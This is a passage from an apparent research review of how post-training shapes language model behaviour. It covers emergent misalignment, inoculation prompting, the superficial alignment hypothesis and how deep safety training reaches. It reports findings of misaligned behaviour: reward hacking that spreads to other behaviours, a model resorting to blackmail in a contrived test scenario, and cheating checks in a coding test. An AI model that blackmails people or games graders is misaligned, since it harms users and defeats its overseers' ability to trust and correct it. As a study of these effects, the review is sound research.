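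This is the best controlled evidence that a reward in one field can improve behaviour in others. It shows narrower generalisation than emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also praises Nazis, because many of the tests measured the same traits that the reward encouraged. A model that learns to be honest about medicine and is then honest about code has applied one trait to a new subject, while emergent misalignment also connects different traits.

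Jagadeesh and colleagues compared results on different alignment tests across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average correlation between tests of only 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, but if a single good-or-bad character controlled everything, a model that did well on one test should usually do well on the others. The weak correlation suggests many partly separate traits rather than one.

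The researchers also tried to make the trained model behave badly. Instructing the models to act like a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. The trained model also stayed better aligned after SFT on bad medical advice, but that test compared it with a model that had not been through this reinforcement learning, so the resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general.

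### Changing what the behaviour implies

If training on a bad answer changes a model's other behaviour because of what the answer implies about the Assistant, then changing that implication should reduce the effect. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction that explains the bad answer to the training prompts, then omits that instruction when the model is in use.

Tan and colleagues tested this using supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1. They took three datasets that normally cause emergent misalignment (insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes) and put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. The trained models showed almost no misalignment in ordinary tests, but they still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The instruction makes the code look malicious, but an assistant that writes insecure code when told to be evil may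 only be following instructions.

Whether an instruction works as inoculation depends on its content. One that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention them failed. In another test, the researchers taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked only after this training.

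Tan and colleagues suggest a mechanism that doesn't depend on characters. In SFT, the push to raise a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If an instruction raises the probability of a flawed line of code from 1% to 60%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.40, so the model changes less and there is less change that could spread to other behaviour. This would also explain why inoculation works on simple habits. A model trained on answers in Spanish and all capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", often used capitals but answered in English.

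Wichers and colleagues support this explanation in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In a toy experiment, instructions that brought out a trait more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in experiments on emergent misalignment, the instructions often fail to bring out bad advice before training, possibly because the model refuses. If an instruction prevented the spread without first making the bad answers more likely, that would be evidence against the mechanism.

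Dubiński and colleagues measured how much inoculation reduces the spread and whether the reduction lasts. They trained GPT-4.1 with SFT on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. During training, the inoculated models also saw the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The table shows how the trained models answered questions that asked for this format.

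| | Not inoculated | Inoculated, instruction absent | Inoculated, instruction present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its name as Hitler | 31% | At most 1% in 7 of 10 models | Nearly 100% |
| Misaligned answers | 11% | 6% | 13% |

Inoculation almost eliminated the Hitler persona in most models, but it only roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. Restoring the instruction brought both back, as did some other instructions, including its opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Similarly, GPT-4.1 models trained on the insecure code for a class were almost never misaligned on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions were framed as class material.

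These results complicate the persona selection model. If the language model had learned only to play an unexpected character when asked, the opposite instruction should not have triggered the persona. The trained behaviour seems to depend partly on familiar wording. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in some contexts.

The weakness may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers. To imitate this with supervised fine-tuning, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to tell obvious lies, with an inoculating instruction. When another model had written the lies, restoring the instruction produced misalignment in 21.6% of answers. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was 11.6%, and merely similar instructions no longer had any effect. They also report that inoculation substantially reduced the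 spread from reward hacking to other behaviours in Anthropic's reinforcement learning.

### Simpler explanations

Several explanations of the spread don't need characters. They overlap with the persona selection model, but each makes a prediction of its own.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Training selects a character | Behaviours typical of the same kind of character change together, unless the prompt accounts for the trained answer |
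| Training erodes earlier safety training | Models without safety training show little or no further change |
| A broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one | Training finds the broad change first, even if a narrow one fits the examples equally well |
| Tasks share computations | Spread depends on how similar the tasks are inside the network |

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) presents the effect as an erosion of safety alignment. That may be part of the cause and could explain why training on even good chemistry answers produced some misalignment. But Wang and colleagues found that SFT on bad advice misaligned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training about as much as it misaligned the standard version. Erosion of safety training also can't explain why training on old names for birds would change a model's answer about the number of US states.

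A broad change may be easier to learn than a narrow one because it requires learning less. To give bad advice only about money, a model has to learn both to give bad advice and to recognise when the subject is money. If every training example is about money, training doesn't reward the model for recognising the subject. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that models reach the general solution more easily than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues then trained a Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules to see if any would lead to a narrower solution. None produced a clearly better-aligned model that had learned the training data equally well. Narrow solutions do exist, since inoculated models write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned in ordinary tests. The idea that broad changes are easier is also compatible with the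 persona selection model, in which the broad change is easy because pretraining has already built the character.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) supports the idea of shared computations. In experiments on six synthetic tasks, misalignment spread further between subjects when the original model was better at the task. This may be because a model handles a well-learned task the same way in every subject, so a change made in one subject affects the others. The persona selection model gives no obvious reason to expect this result.

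*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the persona explanation. Before any harmful training, the researchers measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the average training prompt in the model's activations. They then trained the models with SFT and scored how harmful the models' answers were. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of any one answer, because the researchers first averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts.

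For comparison, Li and colleagues told four untrained models to be evil. The average correlation was only −0.08, so they conclude that the training does something different from switching on an evil persona. But the individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, so the instruction produced no consistent pattern to compare with. The result is still evidence against a single character that takes over everywhere. It is compatible with conditional personas, which should appear most readily on prompts that resemble the training data.

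Li and colleagues also found that different datasets can produce different kinds of misalignment inside the network. In Olmo 3.1 32B, training on bad medical advice produced a direction similar to the one from bad financial advice (a cosine of 0.77) but unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. The persona explanation could account for this only by assuming several evil characters, and it predicts less with each one it adds.

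Nadaf tested whether the link exists before the harmful training starts. In the experiment, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model read the same answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations should reflect only how the instruction described the speaker. The main directions of this difference overlapped across four unrelated subjects about 657 times more than random directions would.

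Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout SFT on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, with no harmful training, made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that the training used an existing representation of the speaker's character. The evidence comes from one model that had already been through post-training, so the representation may not have formed during pretraining.

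Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice on the training subject. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the directions spread misalignment from one subject to another or whether the model needs them to give bad advice at all. Measuring the same directions in inoculated models could help, because those models learn the narrow behaviour with much less spread to other subjects. If the persona explanation is right, the directions should be much less active on ordinary questions in an inoculated model than in one trained on the same answers without the instruction.

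## Does post-training only select from what pretraining taught?

Several of the experiments above suggest that post-training relies on what was already in the base model. For example, refusal in Gemma 2 depends partly on features the base model already had, and turning up existing features in a Qwen base model corrected many of its wrong answers. Some researchers claim much more broadly that almost everything a chat model knows and can do comes from pretraining, and that post-training only selects how the model presents it.

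### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this claim the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA* and gave it its usual wording. They proposed that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. A base model might continue a question as a forum thread, an exam paper or a helpful reply. On this view, post-training makes it give the helpful reply.

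If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, using SFT on just 1,000 example answers and no preference training. They took 750 answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took the other 50 from an existing dataset. The answers had a uniform style across varied questions. People compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of the leading chatbots of April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and 65% of the time for DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

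More data of the same kind didn't seem to help. In a smaller model, a 16-fold increase in examples left answer quality about the same, as judged by ChatGPT. But adding 30 example conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations could hardly have taught the model to converse from scratch, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that it had learned this in pretraining.

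That inference is reasonable, though it rests on only ten test conversations. The main comparison is weaker evidence about knowledge and abilities, because raters choosing between two answers may reward presentation more than correctness. GPT-4's answers also won outright 57% of the time, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

### Comparing the models token by token

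Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and chat models token by token. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

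The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly related to style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". The base model would also have chosen most of the words that carried the facts of an answer. The two models also differed less as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues found similar patterns in two models trained with SFT but not RLHF, so the result isn't specific to human feedback.

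Agreement is high partly because the base model always continued text that the chat model had written, so it never had to produce a good answer on its own. In an answer of 200 tokens, agreement of 77.7% leaves about 45 places where the base model's first choice was different, and any of those choices could have changed the rest of the answer. The experiment is good evidence that the base model can supply the facts once an answer is under way, but it doesn't show that the two models would give similar answers independently.

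Lin and colleagues therefore tried to get good answers from base models without training them further. They wrote a prompt containing general instructions and three example answers, 1,011 tokens in all, and put it before every question. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT scored them for safety. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Base, simple prompt | Base, prompt with three examples | Developer's chat model |
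|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

The prompt closed most of the gap for the smallest Llama model and slightly more than all of it for the other two. But its example answers imitated ChatGPT's structured, friendly style, a style the judges may have favoured. The open models, including those given this prompt, were weak at code and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues say such tasks may still need training.

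### Three meanings of "superficial"

"Superficial" has different meanings in these arguments. It can mean that a change needs few training examples, as in LIMA, or that a prompt alone can produce it, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment. It can also mean that training has to adjust few parameters. With LoRA, for instance, developers keep the original model's parameters unchanged and train a small set of added ones, often less than 1% of the total.

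A change can be superficial in one of these ways but not in another. Training on a single example can alter every parameter in a network. A prompt alters no parameters, but if it contained an entire textbook, much of the knowledge in the answers would come from it.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defined superficial knowledge more strictly, as only what a model can gain from changes to its output layer. It found that these changes made a base model safer and less toxic but left a gap on tests of mathematics and truthfulness, and concluded that alignment is more than superficial. But this definition treats anything that requires a change to an earlier layer as deep, even if the change is tiny.

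### Measuring the change in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, compare these arguments on a single scale by asking how long a program has to be to make a model good at a task. For a task T and a target score δ, they define two quantities:

C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

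C(T, δ | model) = the same length when the program can use the model's parameters for free

The amount of information a model holds about a task is how much shorter the shortest program for the task can be when it has access to the model. A program that solved school mathematics problems without a language model would presumably be very long. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many such tasks once it has access to a pretrained model.

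The program can contain a prompt, examples to train the model on, or the values of added parameters. Text takes up little space because the program compresses it using the model's own predictions. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits.

The same arithmetic helps explain what "selecting" an answer means. A base model gives every possible answer some probability, so in a trivial sense any answer can be selected. But if the model gives each of an answer's 200 tokens a probability of 1/32, picking out that answer takes 1,000 bits of information. The more bits an answer takes to pick out, the more the process resembles supplying the answer rather than selecting it.

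One of the tasks was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Without help, the three base models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. With a program of 4,358 bits, the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, solved 72.2%. The shortest programs mostly used prompts, and the code for running a prompt takes up 3,704 bits. If this program was one of them, the compressed prompt took up 654 bits, or about 82 bytes. That is far too little to teach arithmetic, so the model must have been able to solve most of these problems already.

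Further gains required much longer programs. A program of about 151 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as long, raised the score to only 78.4%, and even the longest programs did little better.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared networks before training, after pretraining and after post-training. With Olmo 3 7B, no program got an untrained network above 1.1% on GSM8K. The pretrained model could reach 67.6%, but this took a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) brought little further improvement. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible, while post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

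This conclusion fits Olmo better than it fits SmolLM3, the smallest model. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% after pretraining to 82.8% after post-training, so post-training did more than make an already achievable score easier to reach. Post-training is itself a program in this framework, and SmolLM3's used about 150 gigabytes of text. Only part of that text concerned mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show how much information the extra 24 points required.

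The comparison has other limitations. Both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K, which could explain some of the improvement. Both models also went through a stage of specialised training between pretraining and post-training, so the difference may include some of its effects. Finally, nobody can calculate the length of the shortest possible program, so every figure is an upper limit.

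### When more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, present the main evidence against the original claim. They used SFT to train Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. Performance kept improving with the number of examples D, roughly following a power law:

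accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, for example, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15. The law can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it hadn't levelled off after a few hundred examples.

The improvement involved more than format. About 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors in Llama 3's answers, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling with more examples. GPT-4o sorted the errors into these categories, so the exact split is uncertain.

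Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether LIMA's evaluation method had hidden this difference. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The mathematics copy solved 46.5% of the GSM8K problems, and the LIMA copy solved 14.7%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems, following the instructions used in *LIMA*, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. A model can evidently win preference comparisons by sounding like a good assistant, even when it gets the problem wrong.

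Another experiment tested whether post-training can teach new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. They asked a direct question about each, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a harder one that built on it, such as who that artist's father is. They tested the base model and a version trained to answer questions in steps. They then either trained each model on the direct questions and answers or put the relevant event in the prompt.

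| | Direct questions: base | Direct questions: trained to reason | Harder questions: base | Harder questions: trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 8% | 32% | 12% | 27% |
| SFT on the new facts | 65% | 81% | 37% | 55% |
| Facts in the prompt | 49% | 86% | 34% | 71% |

SFT clearly taught the models some new facts, so a strict version of the hypothesis, that all knowledge comes from pretraining, is false. The models had trained on the direct questions, so their scores on those mainly show memorisation. Their scores on the harder questions show that they could also use some of what they had learned.

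Raghavendra and colleagues say that training in reasoning made the model better at absorbing new facts. The results in the table support this when the facts were in the prompt. In that case, the reasoning-trained model's score on harder questions rose by 44 percentage points, compared with 22 for the base model. When the models learned the facts through SFT, the gains were nearly the same, at 28 points for the reasoning-trained model and 25 for the base model.

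In reply to the power law, Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that their definition includes a target score. A short program may be enough to score 72% on GSM8K even if scoring 95% would take vastly more information. Both sets of results fit a curve that rises steeply at first and then slowly. But they don't say how short the program must be, or how high the score, for a change to count as superficial, which makes their version of the hypothesis hard to refute.

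All this evidence comes from example answers and prompts, or from models that had been through several kinds of post-training, so it doesn't isolate what preference training adds. Whether long training on checkable problems gives a model new reasoning ability is a separate dispute.

### A small description can have a large effect

A change that can be described in a few hundred bytes may still have large effects. A six-digit code for a safe contains about 20 bits of information, yet it is enough to open the safe. We can infer from the code's length that the contents were there before anyone entered the code, but not how much opening the safe matters.

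On the GSM8K test, a program shorter than many emails turned a language model that failed most of the problems into one that solved nearly three-quarters of them. A similarly short instruction can make a chat model play a villain. These are major changes for someone who relies on the model's answers, even though nearly all of the information behind them came from pretraining.

"Superficial" is therefore a reasonable word for a change that adds little information, but it is misleading if taken to mean that the change has little effect on what a model does. It also doesn't indicate how far into an answer the change extends or how well the change survives further training.

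### How far into an answer safety training reaches

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) ran the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on harmful answers that another model had written, and measured the KL divergence between each model's two versions at every token. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, which means safety training had mainly changed how an answer begins.

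Changing the beginning of an answer can have a large effect because it influences everything that follows. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the harmful requests in a standard test. When researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue from there, the figure fell to 2.1%. The model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way don't go on to help.

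Suppose training only raised the probability of this opening to 99%, and the remaining 1% of answers were harmful at the old rate. The overall rate would be 0.99 × 2.1% + 0.01 × 68.6%, or about 2.8%. The actual chat model had a rate of 0%, so changing the opening alone could account for nearly all of the improvement.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training might change only the opening of a response. People who write example answers for SFT don't normally start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward rarely corrects what would come next.

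*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that once an opening largely determines the rest of an answer, training has little effect on the predictions for later tokens. For example, in SFT the push on a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 5%, 1 − p is 0.95. If a later word already has a probability of 98% given that opening, 1 − p is 0.02.

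A shallow effect is common with some training methods, but developers can avoid it. Qi and colleagues extended the effect further into the answer by adding training examples that start harmfully but end in a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens, averaged over three models, was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged version. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety and found that they differed greatly from the base model throughout answers to safety prompts, but only slightly on general prompts.

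Even where post-training changes the later tokens only slightly, the model may still represent the danger. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn at different points in an answer and examined the activations at those markers. As a harmful answer went on, these activations distinguished it more clearly from harmless text. The concept of harm was apparently active, in the sense used earlier, even where it had little influence on the next token. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, concludes that the evidence for shallow alignment covers selected models and doesn't establish that post-training affects only style.

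### Drifting back under later training

Developers often train a finished model further, for example to specialise it for a new task, and this can weaken what earlier post-training achieved. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models have a kind of elasticity that pulls them back towards their pretraining behaviour. Their theory treats a model as a program for compressing all of its training data. When later training disturbs the model, the damage to its fit with each earlier dataset is inversely proportional to the dataset's size:

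size of dataset × change in KL divergence from that dataset ≈ the same value for every dataset

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the stiff spring a little and the weak one a lot. If the pretraining data were 100 times as large as the post-training data, the model's fit to the post-training data would worsen 100 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

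The calculation assumes the model learns from all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, with different settings. The ratio of their sizes is therefore unlikely to predict the actual damage. The theory is better read as a reason to expect drift than as an estimate of how much will occur.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained small models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews wrote more positive text at first, but lost this tendency faster and ended up more negative than the others. The decline was steep at first and then slowed, and the initial drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. A model that starts out more positive has more positivity to lose, which could explain why it declines faster but not why it ends up more negative.

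The paper's other main test is less convincing. It saved a model at successive points during SFT and found that training a later version on an earlier version's answers was easier than the reverse. The training loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only barely (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the two directions used different answers, and one set may have been easier to predict. The later version had also passed through the earlier state during its own training, so it might return there easily even without a special tendency to revert towards pretraining.

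Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation that doesn't refer to the size of the pretraining data. Each step of SFT changes a token's score in proportion to the target probability minus the current one. They call the effect of the target probabilities the driving force and the effect of the current ones the rebound force. In the simplest case, and leaving out a common factor, the rebound force on a trait is

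−a × Σ pᵢ² + (1 − a) × Σ qᵢ²

Here a is the probability that an answer has the trait, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible next token in answers with the trait, and qᵢ is that token's probability in answers without it. A negative result means a pull away from the trait.

Suppose 90% of a model's answers have the trait, and the answers without it are spread evenly over four openings, so that Σ qᵢ² is 0.25. If the answers with the trait are also spread evenly over four openings, the force is −0.225 + 0.025, or −0.2. If they all open the same way, it is −0.9 + 0.025, or −0.875. Training on a narrow range of answers should therefore produce a less stable trait. In experiments with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, models trained on more uniform safety examples did lose the behaviour faster.

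The formula also predicts a pull in the opposite direction when most answers lack the trait. Huang and colleagues found that models trained to be misaligned returned to normal behaviour after a little training on ordinary answers, so bad behaviour can be fragile too. This result is also compatible with Ji and colleagues' theory, because in both cases the model moved back towards where it had started.

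Elasticity alone has more trouble explaining a result from Huang and colleagues, who trained models to write positive text, reversed this until the models scored about the same as they had at the start, and then repeated the original training. Models with a longer first round of training learned faster in the second, even though all the models began the second round with similar scores. The same happened with negative text, safety and misalignment.

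The first round of training had evidently left effects that the models' ordinary behaviour didn't reveal. A developer who tested only a model's answers could therefore mistake a suppressed behaviour for one that was gone. Huang and colleagues used only SFT, on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so we don't yet know whether preference training leaves similar effects.

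## Which training stage sets a model's values?

It is hard to tell from a finished model's answers which training stage gave it its values. If a chat model declines to take sides on immigration and softens bad news, either habit could come from the pretraining text, the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, or preference training. To find out which stage is responsible, several research groups have tracked what a model favours throughout training, left out a stage, or swapped the data used in one. They infer values from patterns in what a model writes or chooses, so a change in values here means a change in those patterns, whether or not the concepts inside the network have changed.

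### Tracking stances through training

Bhatia and colleagues, whose comparison of PPO and DPO on climate change came up earlier, also followed models through SFT. They chose 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They had each version of a model saved during training answer every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. A model's value on a topic is the average probability of each of the three stances, and these averages add up to 1.

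*Drift magnitude* is the change in one of these averages over a stage of training. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage that passes before the average comes within the margin of error of the highest or lowest level it will reach. If the neutral average rises from 0.3 to 0.7 over 1,000 steps, and comes within the margin of error of 0.7 after 100 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.4 and the drift time is 0.1.

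The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two SFT datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains general tasks with answers by text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model. With WildChat, the smallest Llama model's neutral average on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The researchers saved their first version of the model at about that point, so the change may have happened even sooner. With Alpaca, the neutral average rose by only 0.01, while support rose by 0.15.

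Each dataset moved the model towards the stance most common in it. In WildChat, 72.3% of the conversations related to the test questions were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also picked up political stances from them.

Bhatia and colleagues classified 62% of 500 WildChat conversations labelled neutral as refusals and 38% as balanced discussion. A model that won't discuss immigration therefore gets the same score as one that explains both sides, though most people would say the two have different values.

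After SFT, the researchers trained the models on standard preference datasets using PPO, DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimisation). SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point and mostly stops changing the model once the chosen answer is ahead of the rejected one by a set margin. The table shows how much the average for support changed after training on one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

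| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Only some of these changes are minimal, though Bhatia and colleagues describe them all that way. SimPO's change of 0.18 on immigration is larger than the 0.15 from SFT on Alpaca, a change they count as evidence that SFT gives a model its values. SimPO also lowered the neutral average on immigration by 0.17. If the table describes the Llama model trained on WildChat, as the surrounding text suggests, this drop reversed almost half of the 0.38 rise from SFT.

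The paper attributes the smaller effect of preference training to the data. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style, so the reward should do little to favour one stance over another.

Support may have risen because the reward penalised refusals. Nearly all of the increase under PPO and SimPO came from neutral answers, and a model trained on WildChat probably refuses often. If raters or AI judges prefer full answers to refusals, training will produce more full answers, and some of them will take a side. DPO on the Dolci dataset similarly reduced refusals. Classifying neutral answers as refusals or balanced discussion before and after preference training would test this explanation.

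### Preference pairs that take opposite sides

Bhatia and colleagues then built a preference dataset in which the two answers did disagree. For each of 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer was always chosen in one version of the dataset and always rejected in the other. The table shows how much the average for the rewarded stance changed in the small Llama model trained on WildChat. The last row is the mean over all 11 topics.

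| Topic | PPO: support rewarded | PPO: opposition rewarded | DPO: support rewarded | DPO: opposition rewarded | SimPO: support rewarded | SimPO: opposition rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| All topics | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.17 | +0.01 |

Preference training can evidently change a model's stances greatly when the data reward the change. On abortion, the average for opposition rose by 0.90 under DPO, so it must have been at most 0.10 after SFT and at least 0.90 after DPO.

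That result also conflicts with the paper's conclusion that DPO amplifies stances SFT made likely but only partly moves the model toward stances SFT made unlikely. The immigration results fit this conclusion, but only narrowly. Across all 11 topics, rewarding opposition increased it slightly more than rewarding support increased support, even though opposition was usually rare after SFT. Support may have had less room to rise because it started higher.

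The differences between the algorithms are harder to interpret. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which could explain much of DPO's larger effect. PPO also changed values more when the researchers weakened its KL penalty. In models given SFT on Alpaca instead, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. The paper reports identical magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models in that experiment, so at least one set is probably a mistake, but either set would show that PPO can change values.

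### Gemini with only pretraining and SFT

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported that SFT was also the important stage in much larger models. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and trained them on Google's SFT data for Gemini. They then compared the resulting models with the production models, whose training includes further stages such as reinforcement learning.

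One set of tests posed dilemmas and recorded how often each model made the wrong choice or recognised that it was in a test. Others measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests and how often they refused harmless requests that looked harmful. In a coding test, the models had to speed up a program, and an AI grader checked whether they cheated. The researchers also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The SFT-only models scored much like the production models across these tests, so the team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT combined.

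The team had expected a different result and warns that this one may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini. Many of the behaviours the AI grader flagged in the user prompts were probably false positives. Average scores could also stay similar if reinforcement learning made a behaviour more common on some prompts and less common on others. Without scores for the models before SFT, the comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining.

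### Traits from the model that wrote the answers

Google DeepMind found that deleting the SFT examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly badly as a way to remove it. Its follow-up study examined three traits to find out why. Gemini expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was really 2026 when summarising documents from that year, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario.

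The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data for Olmo 3, whose finished model didn't show these traits, and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time with answers from different models. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model still doubted the date and blackmailed. With Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models, both traits largely disappeared. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 had the same effect as Olmo's, so the source of the answers mattered more than anything peculiar to Olmo's data.

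Distress fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's SFT prompts to Olmo's, but the choice of model to write the answers made little difference. Pretraining also seems to contribute, because the Olmo base model showed much less distress than the Gemini base model after both were trained on the same data.

To find the examples responsible, the team looked at the 734 of the 10,000 prompts for which either Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's answers to these prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest was enough to make the model doubt the date. Using Olmo's answers for the 734 and Gemini's for the rest removed the doubt. But deleting the 734 prompts and training on Gemini's answers to the rest left the doubt almost unchanged. The same was true of blackmail and 540 prompts for which either answer involved roleplay.

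Deleting the date prompts leaves the model with no examples of how to respond to a recent date, so it has to generalise from Gemini's answers on other subjects. Replacement gives it examples of a different response. The researchers aren't sure what the model learns from Gemini's remaining answers. It may infer a Gemini-like character that would also doubt the date, as the persona selection model would predict, or the answers may contain milder forms of the trait that are hard to detect.

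These results are preliminary, and the blackmail scores partly depend on ability. Olmo 3 rarely identified the opportunity to blackmail anyone, so its low score is weak evidence about its values. The transfer also differs from the earlier transfer of a hidden preference for cats and lions, where the student and the judge were copies of the same model. Here, the model that wrote the answers and the model that learned from them had different starting parameters, and the answers that mattered most were related to the trait.

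### Preference training passed on through SFT

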